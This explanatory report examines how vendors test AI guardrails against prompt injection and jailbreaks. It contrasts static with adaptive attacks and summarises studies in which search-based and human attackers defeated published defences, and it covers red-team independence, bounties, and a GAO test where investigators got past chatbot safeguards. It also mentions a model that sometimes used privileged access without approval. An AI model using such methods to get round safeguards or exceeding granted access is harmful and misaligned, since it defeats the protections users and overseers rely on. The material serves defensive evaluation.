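Tests that look more like ordinary work should help. OpenAI simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found about half as many serious warnings as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, despite its clean record in several purpose-built tests. A vendor could also run the same attack in an obviously artificial setting and in a copy of a real customer's inbox, then publish the difference.

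### When teaching to the test is just engineering

A vendor could defend the practice by pointing out that engineers in every field test a product, fix what fails and test again. If the test covers everything that matters, a product that passes does everything it should, however many attempts it took.

The argument is sound for properties with a finite list of cases. Suppose the bakery's assistant may order between one and 50 sacks of flour at a time, and the ordering system accepts whole numbers up to 1,000. The vendor can test all 1,000 and repair the limit until every verdict is right. Because every quantity has been tested, no failure can go undetected. The same is true of an agent with five permitted operations and three kinds of user, because someone can check all 15 combinations. Askarbekuly and colleagues accept this exception in their own study, where they saw nothing wrong with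 programs that listed all 14 of the fixed letter sequences that open certain chapters of the Quran.

It is also sound when the vendor promises only to block a list of known attacks, for the same reason that building a guardrail from such a list is acceptable.

The defence fails for the promise that the assistant will never reveal the recipe, because no list covers every way to ask for a recipe or give one away. Attackers will look for whatever a list leaves out. Most of what buyers want from a guardrail is similarly open-ended, including protection against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

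Vendors can sometimes make an open-ended problem finite by changing the product. If the assistant has no access to the recipe, nobody can get it from the assistant, and the vendor only has to check which files the assistant can open. Even then, the property the vendor can fully check may be narrower than what the customer cares about. An assistant that never orders more than 50 sacks at a time could pass all 1,000 cases and still place ten orders of 50.

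## Attackers who adapt to the defence

The vendor's engineers wrote their 700 attacks and then repaired the guardrail until it blocked all of them. Real attackers instead start with a finished product, find out what it blocks, and change their messages until something gets through.

A *static attack* is one that the tester fixes in advance and doesn't change in response to the defence. An *adaptive attack* is designed or revised for a particular defence. A customer who asks the bakery's assistant for the recipe, gets a refusal and gives up has made a static attack. If she guesses from the refusal what triggers the guardrail and rewrites her request to avoid it, her attack is adaptive.

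Testers usually score a static test by the share of inputs that get through, and an adaptive test by the share of goals the attacker eventually reaches. Suppose a tester takes the vendor's 70 attack ideas, revises each one up to 100 times, and gets 28 of them past the guardrail. The adaptive success rate is 40%, but the advertised 700 out of 700 remains accurate because the guardrail still blocks all the original wordings.

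### Why security assumes an informed attacker

In an 1883 article on military cryptography, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Armies lose equipment and soldiers change sides. An army can replace a key in minutes, but replacing a whole cipher system may take years.

The same reasoning applies to guardrails, because anyone can download Protect AI's detector or buy a commercial guardrail and practise attacking it in private. A vendor can keep its rules secret, but they may leak without its knowledge, and a score that depends on secrecy could then be false.

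Under Kerckhoffs's principle, testers should assume that the attacker knows the design, even though some attackers may not, because a defence that survives an informed attacker will also survive an ignorant one.

### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

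Some of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Others train the model on examples of attacks, screen messages with a separate detector, or add a secret check that a hijacked model should fail.

All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes a message, tries it on the defended system, scores the result, and uses the score to choose the next message. The four families of attack differ in where the proposals come from:

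- Gradient-based methods calculate, from the model's internal numbers, which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successes.
- Search methods have a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts.
- Human attackers use their own ingenuity.

The team picked the methods it thought most likely to work against each defence, so no defence faced all four.

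The human attackers came from an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. People and the search program attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them within 800 tries. The comparison favors the people, because many of them attempted each scenario and the program had a single run. But the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75% of them.

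Static attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had success rates as low as 1%. The search program raised the rates against both defences above 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed every time.

The table shows results from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent encounters planted instructions while doing simulated office tasks. The static figures come from one fixed attack template included in the benchmark.

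| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
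| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A vendor that tested its guardrail on that model with that attack would have got a perfect score even with the guardrail switched off, a problem that a positive control would have revealed.

Part of the rise in success rate from static to adaptive attacks comes from extra attempts, since the search program could try up to 800 messages per scenario. Successful searches rarely took that many. Their median was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence.

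The headline figure of 90% also depends on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, the program succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would raise the GPT-5 Mini figures, but they didn't test that. Some defences also made attackers work harder. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of tries from 13 to 46, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%.

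Keeping MELON's design secret stopped some attacks, but most still succeeded. MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden dummy request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. On an agent built on Meta's Llama 3.3, the search program succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the defence, and in 95% when the team gave it an exact description of how MELON works.

### The precedent in image recognition

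Researchers had already learned this lesson from image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an input, such as a photograph, altered so that a classifier mislabels it. Many developers published defences that stopped the known alterations.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that changed how the field judged such defences. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that many defences reported as highly robust failed against attacks designed for them. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke 13 more, whose developers had already run their own adaptive tests. Carlini and Tramèr were also on the team that attacked the 12 language model defences in 2025.

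Training on a fixed collection of attacks didn't protect image classifiers for long either. According to Nasr and colleagues, real robustness came from generating new attacks against the current version of the classifier throughout its training, and even that protected only against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI took a similar approach when it trained GPT-6 Astra against the automated attacker GPT-Red.

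Defences for language models are harder to test than defences for image classifiers. Standard, inexpensive programs break image defences more reliably than people do, so a developer can learn a lot by running one. In the 2025 study, people were still better than programs at attacking language models. A guardrail vendor therefore can't establish that a guardrail is secure by showing that a standard program failed to break it.

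### Web agents in 2026

Newer defences have the same weakness. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested agents that browse websites for a user. They built pages with misleading pop-ups and counted an agent as compromised if it took the harmful step the attacker wanted, such as requesting a malicious file.

They first ran each defence against fixed pages. Then a small open model acted as the attacker and revised each page, with at most ten tries per page. It had a plain-language description of the defence but no access to its code. The revised pages compromised about 92% of runs on average, both for agents that see only screenshots and for browser agents, which also receive a list of the page's buttons and links.

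The averages overstate the effect of adaptation, because the fixed pages already compromised about 90% of undefended runs, and several detectors never raised an alarm. The results for individual defences are more informative. This table gives compromise rates for browser agents, starting with an older public benchmark.

| Defence | Older benchmark | New fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
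| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | not applicable |
| SnapGuard | 0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| WARD-2B | 0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |

All three defences had perfect scores on the older benchmark. WARD-2B and DeAction lost theirs on new fixed pages, and adapting the attacks made little further difference, so a new static test would have been enough to expose their weakness. SnapGuard still did fairly well on the new fixed pages, and only the adaptive test showed how weak it was. Nearly all its alarms on the fixed pages came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, which the plain borders in the browser screenshots tended to trigger, so the 15.9% was partly a result of how the test drew its pages.

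Zhang and colleagues then trained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. Its compromise rate on the fixed pages fell from 87.0% to 0%, but its false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0% rate even though the bakery's assistant would be unable to use most websites with a pop-up. The 0% rate also doesn't measure how well the retrained version resists an attacker who adapts to it.

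The agents in these tests ran on a small open model that fell for nearly everything, so the best commercial agents may do better.

### An output filter with no leaks

Some defences survive an adaptive attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Pro whose instructions contained three secrets, including a login token. An AI attacker sent the assistant ten messages a round for up to 500 rounds and used the replies to improve its next messages.

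Five defences that told the model how to behave, or screened incoming messages, all gave way between round 39 and round 277. An output filter, which blocks any reply containing text from the secret instructions, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The same filter combined with all the other defences leaked nothing either. (The number of runs implies 15,000 attacks on each version.)

The result depended heavily on the number of attacks. The defence that lasted longest had leaked only a fragment of its instructions after 250 attacks, but it failed after about 2,770. A vendor that stopped at 250 could have reported that no secret leaked under adaptive attack.

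The zero recorded leaks are weaker evidence for the filter than they seem, because the filter and the grader both looked only for exact matches with the original text. If the model had revealed a secret in altered form, the filter would have let it through and the grader would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. It also limited the attacker, which used the grader's scores to decide which attempts to improve and so got no reward for extracting altered secrets. The 15,000 attacks therefore give no upper bound on how common such leaks were.

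The experiment also only partly supports the paper's claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. When the researchers removed the filter and kept all the other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. None of the 23 scored high enough to have leaked a complete secret.

Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. They built both the filter and the attacker, and the paper recommends the company's product by name.

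### Guarantees by design

If the filter's code is correct and every reply passes through it, no reply can contain the exact text of a secret, whatever anyone persuades the model to do. This claim doesn't depend on the 15,000 attacks, which only help to check that the programmers made no mistake.

Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, argues that security should rest on protection of this kind. People often tell him that a defence which works 99% of the time is worthwhile because no security fix is perfect, and he offers SQL injection, an attack on databases, as a counterexample. Suppose the bakery's website pastes the name a customer enters on the order form into a database command. A customer who types a command instead of a name might delete every order. Programmers prevent this with a *parameterised query*, which fixes the structure of the command first and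 treats whatever the customer types as data.

Willison says this protects his systems completely when he applies it correctly. If somebody finds a place where he forgot to apply it, he can fix the mistake and restore full protection. He argues that if the defence were only 99% effective, no activity that relies on such databases would be safe.

A guarantee by design and a measured rate therefore need different evidence. For a guarantee, a buyer needs an argument for why the failure can't happen, plus tests that look for errors in the code. One successful attack shows that the argument or the code is wrong. A measured rate comes without such an argument and holds only for attackers like those in the test.

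Willison's solution doesn't transfer directly to language models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a database language has a grammar that separates commands from data, whereas a model reads both as one stream of text. Some developers therefore put the protection outside the model, in ordinary code that decides which actions an agent may take.

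CaMeL, one such system, works out its plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. If the bakery's owner asks for a summary of a supplier's price list, an instruction hidden in the list can't make the assistant order flour, because ordering isn't in the plan. Narisetty and colleagues report that in tests by CaMeL's developers, no attack within the system's threat model succeeded, and the agent completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their study because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios.

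Narisetty and colleagues take three conditions for such protection from a 1972 report on computer security. The checking code must see every action, attackers must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. A vendor whose product meets these conditions can explain why its score is perfect, and a buyer can check the explanation.

The guarantee covers only the property that the code enforces. A filter at the bakery could block every reply that contains the recipe word for word and still let a paraphrase through. The price list could cause CaMeL's agent to write a false summary, because CaMeL controls the agent's actions, not the accuracy of what it writes. CaMeL's developers also found indirect ways for information to leak. Some jobs also require the agent to follow instructions in outside text. If the owner tells her assistant to follow the instructions in the supplier's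 email, no plan made in advance can separate the supplier's real requests from an attacker's.

Progent checks each action against a written policy, but a language model usually writes and updates that policy, and even reliable enforcement can't correct bad rules. When Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small open model, it cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. This is a useful reduction, but a measured rate doesn't guarantee protection.

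Willison's standard suits a database, where one successful attack can expose every customer, but it is too strict for some other systems. If the worst an attacker can do is order 50 sacks of flour, a filter that stops 99% of attacks may be worth its price, as long as the vendor presents the 99% as a rate and not a guarantee.

### How strong an attacker to assume

A vendor could reply that the attackers in these studies are unrealistic. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, but a customer of a commercial guardrail might never see that score. They also assumed plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how hard it would be to break. Few criminals would spend that much to attack a small business. The researchers themselves say that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

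Ma and colleagues tested a much weaker attacker. It didn't know which defence it faced, saw only whether each attempt worked, and had six rounds to revise its attack. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, it raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%. With the more resistant Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose only to 4.6%. Both figures are well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached against PIGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the studies used different models and counted successes differently. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that 71% applies to the bakery, but not a reason to believe the 0%.

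How fully the user specified the task also changed the result. On the GPT-4o-mini agent, attacks got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user had spelled out the task, and 54.2% when the agent had to work out what to do from the material it read. A threat model that describes only the attacker would not account for this difference. Progent and two similar systems kept the rate at or below 11% for every type of task.

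Attackers can also do their hardest work away from the target system. A bakery might lock out anyone who sends 20 blocked messages, but an attacker can still rehearse on a private copy. Zhang and colleagues took the pages that had reliably compromised one agent and tried them unchanged on agents built on two other models with the same defences. The pages succeeded more than 80% of the time in every combination. Once one capable attacker has found an attack that works, others can reuse it with little effort.

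AI is also making it easier to mount capable attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public competition run by Gray Swan now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But the competitors wrote those attacks against other models, so the attacks are static for the newer ones. The DeepMind team instead had a group of AI agents develop new attacks and share notes. The agents reliably got past models that had looked robust, and did better with a more capable attacking model.

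The team switched off Google's protections outside the model and tested whether models would take harmless but irrelevant actions. The results therefore measure how readily models follow planted instructions, not how often customers would be harmed. They still suggest that an adaptive score can go out of date as attackers improve, even if the product stays the same.

### When developers run their own adaptive attack

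Some developers attack their own product adaptively and still report success. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that uses an ordinary language model to find and delete planted instructions. With GPT-4.1 as that model, the guardrail cut the success rate of static attacks on AgentDojo from 54.53% to 0.00%. The developers then ran an automated attacker against the protected agent, and its five best attack templates succeeded 0.34% of the time.

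That is better evidence than the 0.00%, but the attacker seems to have been weak. Its attempts to get past PromptArmor mostly produced attacks that were less effective and easier to spot. On an unprotected agent, the adapted attacks succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 70% for attacks that the same program had developed without a guardrail. PromptArmor also missed fewer of the adapted attacks (2.26%) than of the others (4.86%).

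A buyer can check any adaptive result by comparing it with the static one. An adaptive attacker can reuse the static attacks, so a competent one should succeed at least as often, apart from chance variation. Narisetty and colleagues' adaptive attack on Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the static attack. They say the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence, and they disclose that their company builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

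The choice of attacking program can decide the result. Kurakin and colleagues tried Siren, the only openly available adaptive attacker they could reproduce, and it rarely succeeded even against older models. A vendor could therefore test its guardrail only against Siren and truthfully report that the guardrail had withstood adaptive attack.

Developers' own adaptive tests have given wrong results before, as with the 13 image defences. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it detected almost all attacks, including adaptive ones, but Nasr and colleagues, who tested it as one of the 12 defences in the 2025 study, got past it in every case they tried.

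This does not show that PromptArmor would fail. Its developers found few false alarms and expect it to improve as language models do. But neither Nasr and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues included it in their tests. In the PromptArmor paper's static comparison, attacks succeeded only 3.18% of the time against MELON, a defence that shares several authors with PromptArmor. The search program of Nasr and colleagues succeeded against MELON between 71% and 95% of the time, depending on the model.

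## What makes a red team independent

Suppose the invented vendor doubts its own attackers and hires a security firm for two days. It gives the firm the guardrail, the 700 inputs and the script that looks for apologies, and the firm sends back a letter confirming that the guardrail blocked all 700. The vendor can now truthfully advertise "independently tested", but the firm has only rerun the vendor's own test.

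In any test, someone picks the tester, pays for the work, writes the attacks, sets how much access the tester gets, grades the results, decides whether to publish them, and edits the report. In the two-day test, the vendor controlled all of these steps, although outsiders did the work.

A vendor that chooses the red team, sets its access and controls publication can change what a buyer eventually reads. It can pick a firm known for lenient tests, and a firm that hopes for repeat business has a reason to stay lenient. If the testers get one afternoon and no information about the guardrail, they have little chance to adapt their attacks to it. The vendor can also commission three tests and publish one, or cut the paragraph about the attacks that worked.

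The table shows the usual arrangement for six kinds of tester, although contracts vary.

| Tester | Who picks and pays | Who writes the attacks | Access | Who grades | Who publishes and edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | Vendor | Vendor's staff | Full, including the code | Vendor | Vendor |
| Commissioned firm | Vendor | The firm, within an agreed scope | Whatever the vendor grants | The firm, often under the vendor's rules | Often the vendor |
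| Bounty | Vendor sets the prize, and attackers volunteer | Participants | A customer's view, sometimes of a special version | Vendor | Vendor |
| Open competition | Organiser and sponsors | Participants | The versions that the organiser can obtain | Organiser | Organiser |
| Government tester | Government | Government staff | An ordinary account, or more by agreement | Government | Government, sometimes with redactions |
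| Uninvited researcher | The researcher or a funder | The researcher | An ordinary account or a downloaded copy | The researcher | The researcher |

Testers who are freer to publish usually have less access to the system. An uninvited researcher can publish anything but may never see the guardrail's rules, while an internal team can read every rule but needs the vendor's permission to publish. Testers also need skill, because one who has no ties to the vendor but is bad at attacking AI systems will still report a perfect score.

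### Sponsored drug trials

The best evidence that it matters who pays for a study comes from medicine. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covered 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The result for side effects came from only four papers, and its interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show a difference in either direction.

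The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A buyer who checked a sponsored report against a checklist would therefore probably find nothing wrong. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists places where the influence could enter, including how the question is framed, how the data are analyzed and which results are reported. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their own results less often.

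Part of the gap may have nothing to do with bias, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of products that already look promising. Cochrane nonetheless attributes the gap to an industry bias that the standard checks don't detect.

Even a ratio of 1.27 could matter a lot to the bakery. Suppose half of all guardrails are strong and always pass an independent test, while weak ones pass it 20% of the time. Then 60% of guardrails pass, and a bakery whose guardrail passes can raise its confidence that the guardrail is strong from 50% to 83%. If sponsorship multiplies the share of passes by 1.27, about 76% pass. The extra passes all come from weak guardrails, because the strong ones were already passing, so a sponsored pass raises the bakery's confidence to only about 66%. Nobody has measured the ratio for AI safety tests, and it could be smaller or much larger.

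### Cylance's malware samples

A 2017 dispute shows what can happen when a vendor gives up control of every part of a test except the attacks. Cylance sold antivirus software that used machine learning to judge unfamiliar files, and it encouraged customers to compare its product with others themselves. One engineer did, using 48 malware samples that Cylance had supplied. According to SC Media's *Cylance denies providing fake malware samples*, only Cylance's product detected all 48, which made the engineer suspicious enough to examine the files more closely.

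SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* reports that only two of the nine files in question contained malware. Cylance's perfect score therefore included seven false alarms. A rival that caught all 41 real samples and ignored the seven harmless files would have scored 41 out of 48, or 85%. The better product could have lost even though the customer ran the test and counted the results honestly.

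In *The truth on broken samples* (2017), Cylance denied trying to rig the comparison. The company had used an automated process to disguise known malware so that products couldn't recognise it from a list, and the process had broken some of the files. It said it had fixed the problem months earlier. Disguising the files was a reasonable precaution against contamination, but the broken files made the score equally misleading whether they were accidental or deliberate.

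Most of the people SecurityWeek quoted thought Cylance had replaced independent testing with something worse. Several of them worked for Cylance's competitors. The head of NSS Labs, a testing company, defended the approach and criticized only its execution.

In 2018, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, whose members include both vendors and testing labs, adopted a standard for such comparisons. Testers who follow it announce their plans beforehand, disclose how they fund the test and give vendors a chance to comment. NSS Labs sued the group and three vendors that year, alleging that they were conspiring against testers who wouldn't follow the standard, and later dropped the case. Vendors may fairly point out a broken test, but the labs had reason to worry about rules that vendors helped to write.

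### Guardrail vendors asked for access

For *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025), Palit and Woods of the University of Edinburgh identified 13 AI guardrail products in the summer of 2024, nine proprietary and four open-source. They could download the open-source products, and they asked the proprietary vendors for trial or limited access to run an outside test. Only four of the nine offered free trials, and the published results cover three.

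The researchers built a set of 500 prompts, 379 of them malicious. They sent each guardrail the user's message alone, then repeated the test with the developer's instructions to the assistant placed before the message. The table shows the three proprietary products and LLM Guard, which is open source.

| Guardrail | Attacks caught, message alone | Attacks caught, with instructions | False alarms, message alone | False alarms, with instructions |
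|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50% | 71% | 5.7% | 14.0% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36% | 48% | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30% | 32% | 8.2% | 9.9% |
| LLM Guard | 60% | 56% | 12.3% | 36.3% |

These products are more than two years old, and current versions may do much better. The refusals are more relevant here, because vendors that expect to do well have more reason to agree to take part. The six missing products may therefore have been worse than the three in the table. They may also have been just as good, but made by companies that never answered a university's email. A buyer can't tell which, and won't learn from a vendor's advertising that a result is missing.

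Palit and Woods suggest that a complete comparison would need a bigger budget or a partner with enough standing to bring vendors together. They name MITRE, an American nonprofit that already runs such evaluations for other security products.

### An open competition

A competition can recruit far more attackers than a vendor could hire. In 2025, Gray Swan, the company whose attacks OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra, ran one with the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 AI models to break their rules in one of 44 specified ways, such as disclosing private data. More than 60,000 succeeded.

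That is about one success in 30 attempts, so a company could fairly say that its agents had resisted 97% of attacks. But the organisers also built a benchmark of 4,700 successful attacks, taking at most five for each combination of model and forbidden behavior. The attacks must therefore have come from at least 940 combinations. With 22 models and 44 behaviors there are 968 in total, so in at least 97% of them the model engaged in the forbidden behavior at least once.

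The organisers then tried the selected attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Most agents broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 attempts per rule. Gray Swan keeps the benchmark private and plans to refresh it through new competitions, which protects it against contamination. Because the benchmark is private, outsiders have to trust the organisers' choice of attacks and their grader, an AI model.

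The one-in-30 figure combines beginners with experts and weak models with strong ones, so it doesn't describe any particular attacker. What counts as a success also depends on the competition's rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition in which an attack also had to stay hidden from the user. An agent that obeyed a planted instruction and then told its user would pass under this rule, though it would fail without the secrecy requirement.

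AI companies and British and American government institutes helped with the later competition. The companies' help gives participants access to current models, but a company that cooperates knows when the test will happen and which version of its model will be tested.

### Covert tests of four chatbots

A covert test removes that advantage. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026 and released its findings that November. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four produced feasible plans for serious attacks, two involving explosives and two involving the electrical grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours. The chatbots' safeguards responded each time by refusing, removing text or suspending accounts, but the investigators always got past them with common techniques.

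GAO did well on almost all of the seven questions. It picked the chatbots from usage statistics, wrote the prompts and graded the results itself, and no company could supply a specially prepared version. Its grading was also unusually thorough. Investigators used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans would work, whereas most guardrail tests rely only on a script or an AI model to grade the answers.

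Even one result like this contradicts a vendor's claim to block everything, but the tests are much less informative about how often such attacks succeed. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. It also says that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. Without a second group that planned the same attacks using only a search engine, it's uncertain how much time the chatbots saved.

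Readers also can't use the results to choose the safest chatbot. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO randomly assigned each chatbot to one scenario and labeled the results A to D instead of naming the chatbots. Even if the names were known, a difference between two chatbots' results could come from their scenarios.

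### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has worked under nearly opposite conditions. In 2026 it spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The arrangement shows what a tester can gain and lose by accepting deep access, though METR was not measuring a guardrail's block rate.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's review was run. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and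 other work.

Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence they had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. METR had kept the right to say that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table describing what was missing.

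The removals make the main finding hard to check. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Estimates in the published benchmark analysis range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method, so readers have to trust METR's judgement in settling on "about twice". Anthropic said the removed details could help other developers speed up, which may well be true, but readers can't check that either.

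Access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report that an outsider would have missed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called it plausible that the true figure was higher than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

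Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He pointed out that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, that METR shares a building with some of them, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. He thought an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for evaluators, including a ban on owning shares in the company they evaluate, but that rule doesn't cover friendships.

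METR's record is some evidence against the harshest version of this criticism. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR deeper access three months later. METR also has other sources of money, and raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises removals, and outsiders can't tell how much that possibility affects what it writes.

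Removing text from a report is more serious when the conclusion depends on that text. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it also withheld some material, but Sato, who works at METR, said the cuts did not affect the conclusions. Disclosing which findings depend on the missing text is therefore more useful than disclosing only that the vendor removed some.

METR has also attacked safeguards directly. In separate three-week exercises in 2026, its staff tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and METR reports finding new vulnerabilities both times. An outside attacker would have had trouble reaching those systems without an invitation.

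### Bounties and unclaimed prizes

A bounty pays anyone who finds a specified kind of flaw. The best-documented bounty for AI guardrails tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen messages and replies for help with weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a reward of up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, and nobody found one.

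If each participant is an independent trial, the rule of three converts zero successes among 183 participants into an upper limit of about 1.6% on the share of such people who could find a universal jailbreak. At that limit, a single attacker would be very likely to fail, but a group of thousands would probably include some who could succeed.

The version in the bounty refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Anthropic built a more permissive one and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. The two results are consistent, because if one person in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 will fail to find one about 58% of the time. The system and the questions had also changed, so the new version may have been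 easier to beat.

Anthropic published results for a redesigned system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026. Red teamers had made about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The system refused only about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A month later, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reported that an automated method had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The classifiers flag many of the method's attempts while it searches, so a company that monitors accounts over time might catch it, even though the classifiers miss the final message.

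Schneier's *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998) warned against reading much into unclaimed prizes. He argued that contests often have unfair rules, that nobody knows how many competent people tried, and that the prizes are too small to pay for expert work. An expert who charges $200 an hour and sees a 10% chance of winning $15,000 can justify only seven and a half hours of work. He concluded that a product that survives such a contest is not obviously more trustworthy than one that never had a contest.

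An organiser can fix much of this by keeping records. Anthropic reported how many people took part and roughly how long they worked, and figures like these show how much effort went into trying to win an unclaimed prize. Its participants averaged about 16 hours each, more than the calculation above would justify, so some evidently worked for interest or reputation. Schneier's argument still applies in full to a vendor that posts a prize on its website and announces a year later that nobody has claimed it, since perhaps nobody tried.

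Anthropic also wrote the forbidden questions, ran the grading and decided what to publish. A bounty mainly makes the choice of attacks independent of the vendor. That is a large improvement on 700 inputs from the vendor's own engineers, but a participant who got the model to help with a kind of harm the questions didn't cover would have won nothing.

### Outsiders' mistakes and motives

Vendors often object that outsiders don't understand the product, and sometimes they are right. The researchers who gave Protect AI's detector a score of zero had probably tested it on a task it wasn't built for. In the tests by Palit and Woods, Lakera Guard caught either 50% or 71% of attacks, depending on whether the testers included the developer's instructions. An outsider who didn't know how customers use the product could easily have published the wrong figure.

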